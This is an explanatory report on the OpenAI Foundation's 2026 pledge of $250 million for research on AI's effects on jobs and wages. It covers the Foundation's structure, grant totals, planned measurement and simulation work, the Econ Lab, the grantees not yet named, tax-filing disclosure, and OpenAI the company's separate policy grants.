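# The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 grants for research on AI's labor-market effects

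## What did the OpenAI Foundation pledge in May 2026?

The OpenAI Foundation is the American nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 27 May 2026 it committed an initial $250 million to grants, partnerships and work of its own on the economic effects of artificial intelligence. Part of the money is for research to measure AI's effects on jobs, employment and wages and to predict future effects, in some cases by simulating whole economies with AI. The rest is for helping workers through the disruption and testing new ways to share the gains. OpenAI the company runs its own, smaller research grants, which people often mistake for the Foundation's.

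### The Foundation and its stake in OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger projects, and the subsidiary soon grew much larger than the nonprofit. Citing tax filings, Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million.

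OpenAI has had its current structure since 28 October 2025, when it completed a restructuring after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

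The Foundation was not the largest single shareholder, but it controls the company through special voting rights that nobody else has. It appoints every member of the company's board and can replace any of them at any time. The two boards have mostly the same members. *Our structure* predates several appointments, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, counted nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on the company's board by October 2026. This overlap is relevant to how independent the Foundation's grantmaking can be.

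Two published figures for the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI measure different things. Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, put it at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). That was the value of a 26% share, which implies a company worth around $500 billion. The higher figure, $167 billion, comes from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained and reported on in December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks it down into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares.

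Those rights appear to be the warrant that the Foundation received in the restructuring, a contract that gives it significant additional equity if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The October percentage excluded them, as Νιάκα (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Foundation*, a Greek report on the filing. Excluding those rights, the stake grew by about $10 billion between late October and the end of December 2025. Most of the apparent jump from $130 billion to $167 billion comes from a change in what the total includes. OpenAI has since raised money at higher valuations, so the holding is probably worth more now.

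The Foundation has $167 billion in assets, more than any other charity in the United States, including Harvard and the Gates Foundation, but it can spend very little of that. It started 2025 with $14 million in available funds, according to Νιάκα. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes its endowment as a single illiquid stake, meaning shares in one company with no ready market. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, which would make the stake easier to turn into grants, but it had not yet chosen a date.

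The pledge equals about 0.15% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025, but it is six times the roughly $41 million the Foundation granted that year.

Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation, despite its name, still qualifies as a public charity rather than a private foundation under American tax law. Private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Public charities have no such minimum, so the pace of the Foundation's giving depends largely on its own promises.

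### How the totals fit together

There are three such promises, which news reports often mention together. Taylor announced the first along with the restructuring. Five months later, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* set out a spending plan for the coming year. Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* announced the third, the economic pledge itself, in May.

| Sum | Announced | Purpose | Time frame |
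|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 28 October 2025 | Health and curing diseases; technical solutions to "AI resilience" | None given |
| At least $1 billion | 24 March 2026 | Life sciences; jobs and economic impact; AI resilience; community programs | "Over the next year" |
| $250 million, "initial" | 27 May 2026 | Economic research; support for workers; new ways to share AI's gains | None for the whole sum |

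Adding these sums together would count some of the money twice or even three times. Taylor wrote that the $1 billion "includes early investments toward" the $25 billion. Only part of the $1 billion falls within the $25 billion, at least as the Foundation first worded it, because community programs and jobs appear only in the March list.

It is less clear how the $250 million relates to the other two sums, since Siddarth and Zaremba do not tie it to either. It fits the March plan well. Jobs and economic impact was one of the plan's four areas, and Taylor had said the Foundation would share more about it "in the coming weeks". But the pledge has no closing date, so some of the money could go out after the plan's twelve months end.

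Whether the $250 million also counts toward the $25 billion depends on what "AI resilience" means. In October 2025 Taylor described it as practical technical work and compared it to the cybersecurity that protects banks and power grids. Research on wages does not obviously fit that description, but the Foundation has since broadened the term. Its job advertisement *Head of Econ Lab*, for the leader of the small team that will choose economic research projects, places the post in the AI Resilience program and includes "the future of the economy" in that program's work. Heath (2026) also treated the pledge as an early part of the $25 billion in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, which is based on an interview with Zaremba. Most likely, the $250 million belongs to both larger totals and adds to neither, though the Foundation's announcements do not confirm this.

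### The announcement

Wojciech Zaremba, one of the two authors, is a co-founder of OpenAI who moved to the Foundation in March 2026 to run AI Resilience. His co-author, Divya Siddarth, previously co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on giving the public a say over AI. They argue that nobody knows how far or how fast AI will change the economy, and that waiting to find out would leave too little time to build anything. They want to fund institutions and policies that people can test on a small scale now and expand if needed.

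They divide the work into three areas. The first, "understanding the shift", covers independent measurement and forecasting, and includes most of the work relevant to research on jobs. It uses terms from labor economics. Employment is the number of people in paid work, and wages are what they earn. Labor share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay, while the rest goes to the owners of capital. If an economy earns $100 and workers receive $60, the labor share is 60%. If income then grows to $120 while pay stays at $60, the share falls to 50%, although nobody has taken a pay cut. Siddarth and Zaremba particularly worry about this case. A falling labor share could weaken workers' bargaining position, and would make gross domestic product a poorer guide to how well people live.

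Two American examples serve as models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is the federal agency that produces official figures on employment and wages. O\*NET is a government database that describes occupations by their tasks and skills, and researchers use it to work out which parts of a job AI could do. The aim is to have "BLS-like" capacity and modernized "O\*NET-like" systems in countries around the world.

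The second area, "supporting the transition", covers people whose work AI disrupts soon. It includes help while they look for jobs, easier access to unemployment insurance, and wider use of insurance that covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Siddarth and Zaremba concede that traditional retraining has a mixed record. They also want to give workers some influence over how employers adopt AI, and to strengthen the public agencies that would have to run any new program.

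The third, "Building economic security", concerns a more extreme future in which much less income reaches people through wages. Its ideas include shifting taxes from labor toward capital, creating public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska, and giving people lasting claims on growth in the form of income, capital or access to computing power. At this stage, the Foundation proposes to turn such ideas into testable designs.

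Siddarth and Zaremba did not say how the $250 million divides among the three areas, so research on jobs and wages could receive most of the pledge or only a modest share. Press accounts have blurred this split. Heath described the full amount as money for "researching" economic futures. The headline on a Reuters report, in Allwork.Space's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers* (2026), presented it as help for workers facing disruption, although the article covered all three areas.

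The Foundation will distribute the money to outside organizations through grants, open calls for proposals and partnerships with institutions. It also intends to run some projects with its own staff, which it had barely begun to hire in May 2026. Inside Philanthropy noted that the Foundation still had no executive director a month after the pledge. In August, the Foundation was advertising more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations.

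Siddarth and Zaremba said they expected to announce the first initiatives "later this year" but gave no more specific date. In early November, none of the ten headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page mentioned the economic program by name.

### Committed, approved and disbursed money

Grant money goes through three stages. A funder commits money by pledging it publicly, then approves it by awarding a definite amount to a named recipient, and disburses it by paying the recipient. Each stage can come long after the one before, so a funder can truthfully announce a large pledge while having paid out very little.

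The Foundation's grants to community groups show the gap on a small scale. In 2025 it committed $50 million to a People-First AI Fund. That December it approved $40.5 million of this for 208 American nonprofits, for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). It approved the other $9.5 million in June 2026. Each grant counted as disbursed only when it reached the nonprofit's account.

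The Foundation moved faster on a second round. It was planning to give another $50 million in June 2026, and by 1 October its *Supporting Communities* (2026) listed all 163 recipients. Other programs were slower to pay out. In June, Zaremba was still finalizing more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, and the Foundation had paid none of that money.

The same distinction applies to the March plan. Taylor said that the Foundation expected to "invest" at least $1 billion within a year, but "invest" could refer to any of the three stages. In August the Foundation described itself as "well on our way" to the goal, without giving a figure. More specific information came in December, with coverage of the tax filing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of that news, the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants over the previous eight months and had paid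 out several hundred million dollars. It had therefore approved enough grants to meet the target months early, but had not yet paid out that much. The summary does not break down either amount by program, so it does not show how much of the $250 million, if any, had been approved or paid.

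## What research on jobs and wages is the pledge meant to fund?

Siddarth and Zaremba list most of their research plans under "understanding the shift", but group economic simulation with long-term ideas for sharing AI's gains. They name no specific projects, but each of their aims implies a kind of product and some likely users.

| Research item | Area of the pledge | Likely product | Likely users |
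|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement and forecasting | Understanding the shift | Regular indicators and forecasts of AI's effects on work | Governments, employers, unions |
| "BLS-like" statistics | Understanding the shift | Surveys and payroll data on jobs, pay and job changes | Statistical offices, labor ministries, central banks |
| "O\*NET-like" map of work | Understanding the shift | A database of the tasks in each occupation | Researchers, colleges, careers advisers |
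| Where AI's value goes | Understanding the shift | Estimates of who receives the gains | Finance ministries, tax authorities, unions |
| Economic evaluations in poorer countries | Understanding the shift | Studies of whether AI tools help the people who use them | Local governments, aid agencies |
| Multi-agent simulations | Building economic security | Models for trying out policies in several possible futures | Finance ministries, designers of taxes and public funds |

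### Measuring work and who gains from AI

Siddarth and Zaremba promise "independent measurement and forecasting infrastructure", but they do not specify what to forecast, how far ahead, or how to score the forecasts. The rest of their plans for this area concern measurement. This emphasis makes some sense, because forecasters need reliable figures to check their predictions against.

The "BLS-like" systems would measure employment, wages, the behavior of firms, and transitions, which are moves between jobs or into and out of work. Employment totals can hide transitions. If 1,000 call-center workers lose their jobs in the same month that care homes hire 1,000 other people, total employment stays the same, although the call-center workers may be unemployed or earning less. Data on firms would show whether companies that adopt AI then hire fewer people, cut pay or expand. To produce that data,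 a statistical office has to link each company's reported AI use to its payroll.

American officials already survey households and employers every month, so a grant in the United States would probably add detail to existing figures. In a country that surveys its workforce only every few years, a grant might pay to collect the basic figures. Siddarth and Zaremba want these systems to be useful worldwide but do not say where they would start.

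The "O\*NET-like" map would describe what work jobs involve. Researchers often estimate an occupation's exposure to AI, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a bookkeeper has ten tasks and AI can do six of them, exposure is 60%. That doesn't mean 60% of bookkeepers will lose their jobs, because an employer could cut staff or keep everyone and have them spend more time advising clients.

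For this reason, Siddarth and Zaremba call the study of automatable tasks useful but incomplete. They also want to know how employers bundle tasks into jobs, and whether AI replaces people or creates new work for them. A modernized map would need frequent updates, since AI may become able to do new tasks within a year. They would also link the map, where appropriate, to information on workers' location, demographics and career stage. Researchers could then see, for example, whether newly qualified bookkeepers lose work while experienced ones do not. This detail requires larger samples and more care with privacy.

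One of Siddarth and Zaremba's central questions is who receives the gains from AI. If an accounting firm uses AI to prepare a tax return for $100 less, the $100 might go to its accountants as higher pay, to the firm as higher profit, or to the client as a lower price. The government may collect some of it in tax. Some may go to the owner of the AI model as economic rent, which is income from controlling something scarce, beyond what it takes to keep that thing in use. That owner could be OpenAI, which is one reason the independence of this research matters.

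A project on this question would have to combine payrolls, company accounts, prices and tax records, often from different agencies. Part of the gain might not appear in any of these records. Someone who gets free legal advice from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer is better off, but their income is the same. Siddarth and Zaremba therefore want measures of what people can do and obtain, as well as what they earn. These are harder to build than wage statistics because free advice has no price to record.

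The Foundation also plans to fund economic evaluations, which it considers especially urgent in low- and middle-income countries. For example, a researcher might give an AI tool to some small traders and compare their earnings with those of similar traders who don't have it. The stated aim is to learn how AI can help people in different places, which is narrower than asking whether it helps or harms them. Such studies could miss job losses elsewhere in the economy, and measuring those would require better local statistics. Siddarth and Zaremba also mention "diffusion models", by which they appear to mean ways of spreading a technology through a country, not the image-generating systems of the same name.

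Some of the Foundation's other work in poorer countries is easy to confuse with these evaluations. Its *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes $60 million from the Civil Society and Philanthropy team for forecasts of weather and crop disease.

Some research also falls under support for workers. Siddarth and Zaremba want rigorous evaluations of transition programs that test, among other things, whether the programs lead to better and more stable work. Suitable subjects might include the pilots planned by RAISE US, a new nonprofit with more than $500 million to spend on education and training. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists the Foundation among the nonprofit's anchor partners.

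The Foundation has also invited members of the public to describe what they are seeing in their work and communities. Researchers can use these accounts to find changes that existing surveys do not cover, but not to estimate how common those changes are, because people with strong experiences are more likely to write in.

### Simulating future economies

In one sentence near the end of their announcement, Siddarth and Zaremba single out "multi-agent economic simulations", which would use AI to explore how an economy could change as the technology improves. They want to combine these with scenario planning. In a multi-agent simulation, many simulated households and firms make their own decisions about work, spending and hiring, and those decisions together produce wages and unemployment. Using AI could mean that a language model decides for each household, or only that AI helps researchers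 build a more conventional model. Scenario planning means describing several different futures and checking how a policy would do in each, without deciding which is most likely.

This sentence follows proposals for windfall taxes, public wealth funds and lasting claims on growth, which suggests that simulations would be used to test such policies before anyone depends on them, rather than to forecast next year's unemployment rate. No country has yet had an economy in which most income comes from AI, so policymakers have no record of how these policies would work in one.

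One proposal would need both simulation and measurement. Siddarth and Zaremba suggest that tax rates or dividends could change with indicators such as labor share or the number of workers that AI displaces. A government might, for instance, raise its tax on capital by one percentage point for every point the labor share falls below 58%. Researchers could use a simulation to study whether this rule would protect household incomes or drive investment away. To apply the rule, the government would need the measurement projects to supply a labor-share figure that was prompt, accurate and hard to manipulate.

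Measurement and simulation produce different kinds of evidence. Statisticians can check an employment figure against payroll records, but they cannot yet check a simulation of an economy that does not exist. Short summaries of the pledge can omit this difference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a Foundation board member, said the money would go to "measurement, transition support, and new approaches to broadly shared prosperity" in a post quoted by the news site American Bazaar. He did not mention simulations, so readers who hear about them elsewhere could easily assume they count as measurement.

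### The Econ Lab

Simulation is also part of the plans for the Econ Lab, according to the OpenAI Foundation's advertisement for the head of the lab, which was online by 19 August. In May, Siddarth and Zaremba had said only that the Foundation would build a team to do some of the work directly.

The lab is premised on an extreme case, in which AI matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. The Foundation thinks "the standard toolkit likely won't cut it" in that case. It wants the lab to run a "portfolio of bets", meaning several separate projects that need not fit into one theory. One example is "speculative infrastructure like world-simulators". The Foundation does not define "world-simulators", but the term fits the simulations in the May announcement. Other projects could develop new economic frameworks or build a field of "AGI-serious" economic thinkers. AGI, or artificial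 general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can.

The lab's listed tasks do not include official statistics, so someone else at the Foundation may handle the "BLS-like" and "O\*NET-like" projects. The Foundation has not said who would.

The head would first work out how to find out what very capable AI means for the economy and which policies might help. The head would then turn proposals and other approaches from outside into a few projects, each with a person responsible for it, and decide whether to carry out each one through a new employee, a grant, a fellowship, an adviser or commissioned research. This choice affects how much control the Foundation keeps. An employee works under its direction and a commissioned researcher usually answers a question it has set, while a grantee often has more freedom to choose the question.

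Project leaders would work independently but meet to criticize one another's work, so that they could learn from each other's projects. The head would drop projects that were not working and put more into those that were.

The head's duties include giving the Foundation's leaders enough information to trust the portfolio "without reviewing every proposal". Much would therefore depend on one person's judgment. The Foundation wants someone who has done serious economic work in government, industry or markets, has experience with politically sensitive or heavily scrutinized work, and is comfortable turning down "smart, credentialed people". The base salary is $300,000 to $600,000 a year.

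The head would hire a small team of people with different views. The Foundation suggests an economist with practical experience, a specialist in growth or theory, and "a leader in gradual disempowerment". Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the economy and government as AI takes over work that once depended on them.

A team that expects AI to transform the economy may be slow to notice evidence that the economy is changing less than they thought. The Foundation wants a "grounded real-world economist" and requires the head to be able to explain the work to traditional economists, both of which could help. But the head must also take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, so a thorough skeptic is unlikely to get the job.

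Large simulations could also require a lot of computing power. Another team within AI Resilience plans to give grantees access to AI systems, partly through OpenAI the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Resources*. The Foundation mentions biosecurity, model safety and cybersecurity as fields that could benefit, but not economics. Still, researchers running simulations with thousands of AI agents would be obvious candidates, and some of their support might come as access to OpenAI's models instead of cash.

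It is unclear who leads the economic work as a whole. In June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was part of the broader resilience agenda, but that the Foundation was developing it "as a separate program" because of the scale of the economic transition. By August, the Foundation was advertising the Econ Lab post within AI Resilience. On 1 October, the Foundation's home page listed three priority programs, none specifically economic. Inside Philanthropy's June list of the Foundation's key people included leaders for life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, but nobody whose main job was the economic program.

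The Foundation does not appear to have announced a head of the Econ Lab. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a job site, was still advertising the post on 10 September, but the Foundation no longer listed it among its open roles by 23 October. It may have filled the post, withdrawn it or paused the search. On 19 November, the Foundation was advertising four other AI Resilience jobs but none for economists, so it was not publicly recruiting the rest of the lab's team through its own listings either.

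### What the Foundation has not disclosed

The Foundation has not published a budget for the research strand or for the Econ Lab. Even a breakdown of the $250 million by area would not show how much goes to research, because some of the research (evaluations of worker programs and economic simulations) falls outside the measurement area.

The Foundation has not published selection criteria. Siddarth and Zaremba ask for "ambitious work that matches transformative change", including ideas they have not thought of. Applicants cannot tell from this how the Foundation would compare a modest improvement to a wage survey with a risky simulation. It has also not said whether outside experts will review proposals, or whether grantees must publish their data and results. In March, Taylor wrote that the Foundation had begun talking to economists, unions, small business owners and policymakers, and those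 conversations could influence its priorities.

The OpenAI Foundation promised open calls, but it does not appear to have opened one for research on jobs and wages. Its news page still showed no such call on 23 November. In October, it joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million partnership that has an open call, but for proposals to use AI in city services. Economic mobility is one of the partnership's themes, so some projects may affect people's job prospects, but its purpose is to improve services.

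The research strand also has no published measures of success. Siddarth and Zaremba say how they would judge help for workers, and they want designers of new economic policies to specify what evidence would show that a policy works. For the research, they promise only to share what they learn, and they set no targets for how many countries should have better statistics, how quickly new figures should appear or how accurate forecasts should be.

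The Foundation has given more detail about other programs. Its farm program aims to reach 100 million farmers in three years. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants and gave examples of the projects. These programs had already chosen recipients when they announced the money, whereas the economic pledge came before any grants, so the missing details were understandable in May. Six months later, however, the Foundation had still not published comparable information about its research on jobs.

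## Which grantees has the Foundation named since the pledge?

The Foundation does not appear to have named any grantees for the research strand. Siddarth and Zaremba named none in May, and on 5 November the Foundation's news page listed no grants for economic research. Of its ten items, seven were about other grant programs, two about new directors and one about job openings. A university or think tank could still have announced a grant on its own website. Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce their first initiatives in 2026.

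The lack of economic grantees on the Foundation's news page is only weak evidence that it has made no economic grants, because it can be slow to publish them. In an essay in early June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation would share more than $130 million of AI resilience grants "publicly soon". None of the ten headlines on the news page announced them, and on 1 October the Foundation's home page still linked to the June essay as the latest from AI Resilience. The Foundation may also have approved economic grants without announcing them. It could announce them under another name, since Zaremba called the economic work the "Jobs and Economic Futures program".

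OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange and the 14 policy grants in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* come from the company, not the Foundation.

### What the Foundation announced instead

Between June and October 2026, the Foundation announced at least seven other awards or programs.

| Date (2026) | Program | Amount | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | People-First AI Fund, end of first round | $9.5 million | 6 nonprofits | Mostly health care |
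| 13 August | Breakthroughs to Follow-Through | $100 million | Common Health Coalition | Hepatitis C treatment, at first |
| 10 September | AI forecasting for smallholder farmers | $60 million | 6 organizations | Weather and crop disease |
| 15 September | Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | Health research projects | Medical data |
| 21 September | Voice technology | Unclear | Unclear | Access to AI by voice |
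| 1 October | People-First AI Fund, second round | $50 million | 163 nonprofits | Community services, arts, local news |
| 14 October | Cities Deliver, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | Not yet announced | City services |

There is no sign that any of this money comes from the $250 million, and none of these programs is designed to measure AI's effect on employment or wages. Several belong to the Foundation's Civil Society and Philanthropy program. Makanju's August essay launching that program, *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, described the Foundation's work on jobs and the economy as a separate effort. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* counts the fund's second round toward the $1 billion plan from March and does not mention the economic pledge.

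The farm program's methods are the closest to those of the research strand. The University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley will help national weather agencies adapt AI models to predict things that matter to farmers, such as when the monsoon will start. The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center will forecast wheat disease. Precision Development and Digital Green will turn forecasts into advice that farmers can get on their phones. The sixth recipient is AIM for Scale, which gets its money through the University of Notre Dame. The program covers South and Southeast Asia and East Africa.

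The OpenAI Foundation justifies the spending by citing randomized trials in which farmers who got timely forecasts changed what they planted and how they spent and invested, which can raise their incomes. Siddarth and Zaremba's "economic evaluations" could use the same method, but the farm grants mainly pay to produce and deliver forecasts. Even a trial that found higher incomes would reveal little about whether AI replaces workers, because the farmers are using AI to get information they did not have before, not competing with it for work.

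Cities Deliver has a more obvious link to jobs because one of its themes is economic mobility. It will give $500,000 to $2 million each to nonprofits and civil society institutions that work with city governments, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. If all $50 million went to grants of that size, it would fund 25 to 100 projects. For example, a project might use AI to match unemployed residents with vacancies and count how many find work. The count would help a city decide whether to keep the service, but it would not show how AI affects the city's total employment. Applications closed on 29 November, so the list of recipients may not appear until 2027.

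The People-First AI Fund gives unrestricted grants. The 163 nonprofits in the second round will receive an average of about $307,000 each. The OpenAI Foundation's examples include Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance in California, which is testing AI tools to help take on new clients. Such a group may well learn how AI changes its own employees' work, but the grant does not require it to study or publish the results. The six nonprofits that shared the last $9.5 million of the first round include Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get their hospital bills forgiven, work that affects household finances but has little to do with wages.

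The voice announcement came out on the same day as a related Gates Foundation project. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that the OpenAI Foundation is one of 60 partners in a coalition that wants AI tools to work in more languages. The coalition hopes to reach more than 3 billion people over five years, partly by coordinating existing projects. The OpenAI Foundation's voice work appears to be connected to this effort, which concerns access to AI rather than its effects on the labor market.

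The Foundation's partnership with RAISE US is closer to the economic pledge than any of these programs, but it supports education and training rather than research.

The second People-First round also gives a rough idea of how long an open call takes. Applications opened on 15 June and, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities*, closed on 15 July. The Foundation named the recipients on 1 October, three and a half months after applications opened. If it opened a call for research on jobs in early December 2026, at the same pace it would name the grantees in late March 2027. Research proposals could easily take longer, because reviewers would have to check their methods and arrange access to data.

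### How quickly the Foundation is making grants

The Foundation awarded roughly $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to a New York Times report of 1 December 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of it went to the first 208 recipients of the People-First AI Fund, which had nearly 3,000 applicants. Because the 2025 total was mostly one large batch of small grants, it gives little indication of how the Foundation would handle a research program.

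The Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in eight months of 2026 and paid out part of it. That is an average of $125 million a month, compared with about $3.4 million a month in 2025. The $1 billion figure comes from two Chinese reports, one from 凤凰网 and the other 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). Both date from 4 December, so the eight months run from about the beginning of April to the end of November.

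The $1 billion figure cannot come from the tax filing, which ends on 31 December 2025. 东方财富网 gives the figure immediately after a statement from a Foundation spokesperson, so the Foundation probably supplied it. There is no public list of grants to check it against.

The Foundation's announcements account for only part of the total. The awards in the table with known amounts add up to about $345 million, excluding Cities Deliver, which has not announced its recipients. The Foundation also announced $100 million for life sciences in April and was finalizing the $130 million for AI resilience in June. Together these come to roughly $575 million, which leaves about $425 million of approved grants unexplained. This estimate is rough because some published amounts are minimums and the voice program may have a large budget.

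The gap is big enough to hold the entire $250 million pledge, but all of the missing money could just as well be for health or AI resilience grants. When the OpenAI Foundation restated its $1 billion goal on 20 August, it named three of the plan's four areas and left out jobs and economic impact. It introduced the three with "including," so it had not necessarily dropped the fourth, but it evidently had no progress on economic grants that it wanted to publicize. At about the same time, it was still recruiting a head of the Econ Lab. A slow start seems more likely than a large set of secret research grants, although the Foundation could pay for better employment statistics without waiting for the lab.

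### What the tax return for 2026 could reveal

Outsiders will eventually be able to check the Foundation's tax return for unannounced grants. American charities file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service each year and must give a copy to anyone who asks. Schedule I of the form names each American organization that received more than $5,000 in grants during the year, with the amount and a short description of the purpose. A reader could search it for universities, think tanks and forecasting groups, then remove the grants the Foundation has already announced.

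The Foundation's return for 2026 is due on 17 May 2027, because the usual deadline of 15 May falls on a Saturday. The Foundation can get an automatic six-month extension, to 15 November 2027. Its return for 2025 became public only around the beginning of December 2026, which suggests that it used most or all of the extension. If it does the same for 2026, a research grant that it approved in June 2026 could stay out of public view for about 17 months.

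Even then, Schedule I may not give the full picture. It lists the organization the Foundation pays, which may not be the one that does the work. For example, AIM for Scale's share of the farm money would probably appear under Notre Dame. The description of a grant's purpose can also be as brief as "general support", which would not show whether the recipient studies wages.

Grants abroad are harder to trace. Charities report them in a different section, Schedule F, which generally gives the region and purpose of a grant but not the recipient's name. This is a serious limitation for a program meant to improve employment statistics around the world. A grant to a statistics institute in Kenya might appear only as a sum for research in sub-Saharan Africa.

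The Econ Lab could also pay for research in ways that Schedule I does not itemize. Salaries for its own economists would not be grants. Commissioned studies may count as payments to contractors, and Form 990 names only the five highest-paid. For fellowships paid directly to individuals, the return gives totals by type of support but not the fellows' names.

Many charities record a grant as an expense when they make a firm promise, even if they will pay it over several years. A $10 million grant in the 2026 return might include money that the recipient will not receive until 2028. If a grant is conditional, the charity may not record it until the recipient has met the conditions.

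Grantees' tax returns are less useful, since public charities can remove donors' names from the copies they release. But universities often announce large grants, and economists normally name their funders when they publish a paper. These announcements and papers could identify a research grantee months before the Foundation's return does.

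## Which research grants come from OpenAI the company instead?

Several think tanks and economists have received grants in 2026 to study AI and the economy from OpenAI the company rather than its Foundation. The company has two programs that overlap heavily with the Foundation's research strand. Through one, it awarded $1 million in August to 14 projects on economic and social policy. The other, the Economic Research Exchange, opened in June and pays academic researchers to study AI's economic effects using data on how people use OpenAI's products.

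The dates make these programs easy to confuse with the Foundation's pledge. The company published its call for policy ideas in April, the Foundation made its pledge on 27 May, and the company launched the Exchange 12 days later. When the company announced its policy grants on 17 August, anyone waiting for the Foundation's first economic initiatives could easily have mistaken these grants for them. The numbers are also easy to mix up. The company's policy grants total $1 million, while the Foundation's March plan is for at least $1 billion. There are 14 policy grants and 14 entries in the first group of Exchange researchers, with no overlap between the two lists.

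OpenAI explained that the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, funds and administers a separate grant program on AI and mental health, and that those grants are unrelated to the Foundation's initiatives. The application page for the policy grants has no such explanation. But OpenAI announced the policy grants as fulfilling a promise in the company's own policy document and did not mention the Foundation. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, commented on them in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026).

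### The 14 policy grants

Alongside its policy proposals, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) offered research grants of up to $100,000 each, along with up to $1 million in API credits. These credits pay for using OpenAI's models from other software. A think tank could use them to have a model sort thousands of job advertisements, but not to pay the person who checks the results.

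OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required applicants to pick a specific proposal from the April document and explain how they would develop, evaluate or challenge it. Applicants could criticize the proposals, but the company had already chosen the topics. An economist who wanted to know whether AI had reduced the pay of junior accountants, for example, would have had to connect the question to one of OpenAI's proposals.

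OpenAI reported more than 400 responses, but the number of full applications may be different. It had already counted that many by 9 June, when it stopped taking submissions by email, but its application portal had a deadline of 28 June. Some of the 400 may also have been comments or early suggestions. A success rate of 14 in 400, or 3.5%, is therefore only a rough guide to how competitive the grants were.

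The cash averages about $71,000 per project, plus at most the same amount again in credits. OpenAI did not say how it divided the money. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027. A small team can write a useful policy paper on that budget, but it can't follow workers long enough to see how AI changes their careers.

Six of the 14 projects are mainly about work and incomes. One is a joint commission of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and the Urban Institute, a liberal one. It will write scenarios in which AI causes low, moderate and high disruption to employment and skills in the United States, then link indicators of disruption to "policy playbooks". For instance, if hiring of new graduates fell for three straight quarters, states might switch from the low-disruption playbook to the moderate one and extend unemployment benefits. With this approach,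 nobody has to decide in advance which scenario is right, but it needs figures that come out quickly and can distinguish the effects of AI from those of an ordinary recession. The Foundation has promised to pay for better figures of this kind, among other things.

Windfall Trust, which works on economic policy for advanced AI, will also use scenarios. It plans to expand a network of working groups in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. Economists, policy specialists and pollsters will discuss how different AI futures could affect public finances, labor markets and welfare. Another group will work on coordination between countries. Windfall Trust will publish summaries of the main groups' conclusions, so the project will mostly produce expert judgment rather than new evidence.

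The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, will examine how AI's productivity gains are shared among Europe's workers, firms, sectors, regions and countries, and compare the EU with the United States. Siddarth and Zaremba ask nearly the same question in the Foundation's pledge. CEPS will synthesize existing studies, though, so it won't be able to tell where the gains went if those studies lack the evidence. It will use the synthesis to propose changes to social spending and safety nets.

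The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, will estimate how AI could change where governments get their revenue. Suppose an insurer replaces $10 million of its payroll with AI. The government loses the income and payroll taxes on those wages. It may recover some of that by taxing the insurer's higher profits, or shareholders' gains when they sell their shares, but at different rates and perhaps years later. The Tax Foundation will judge possible reforms by their neutrality, simplicity, transparency, stability and economic efficiency. OpenAI's summary does not list fairness between rich and poor as a criterion, although it is a large part of the debate about taxing AI's gains.

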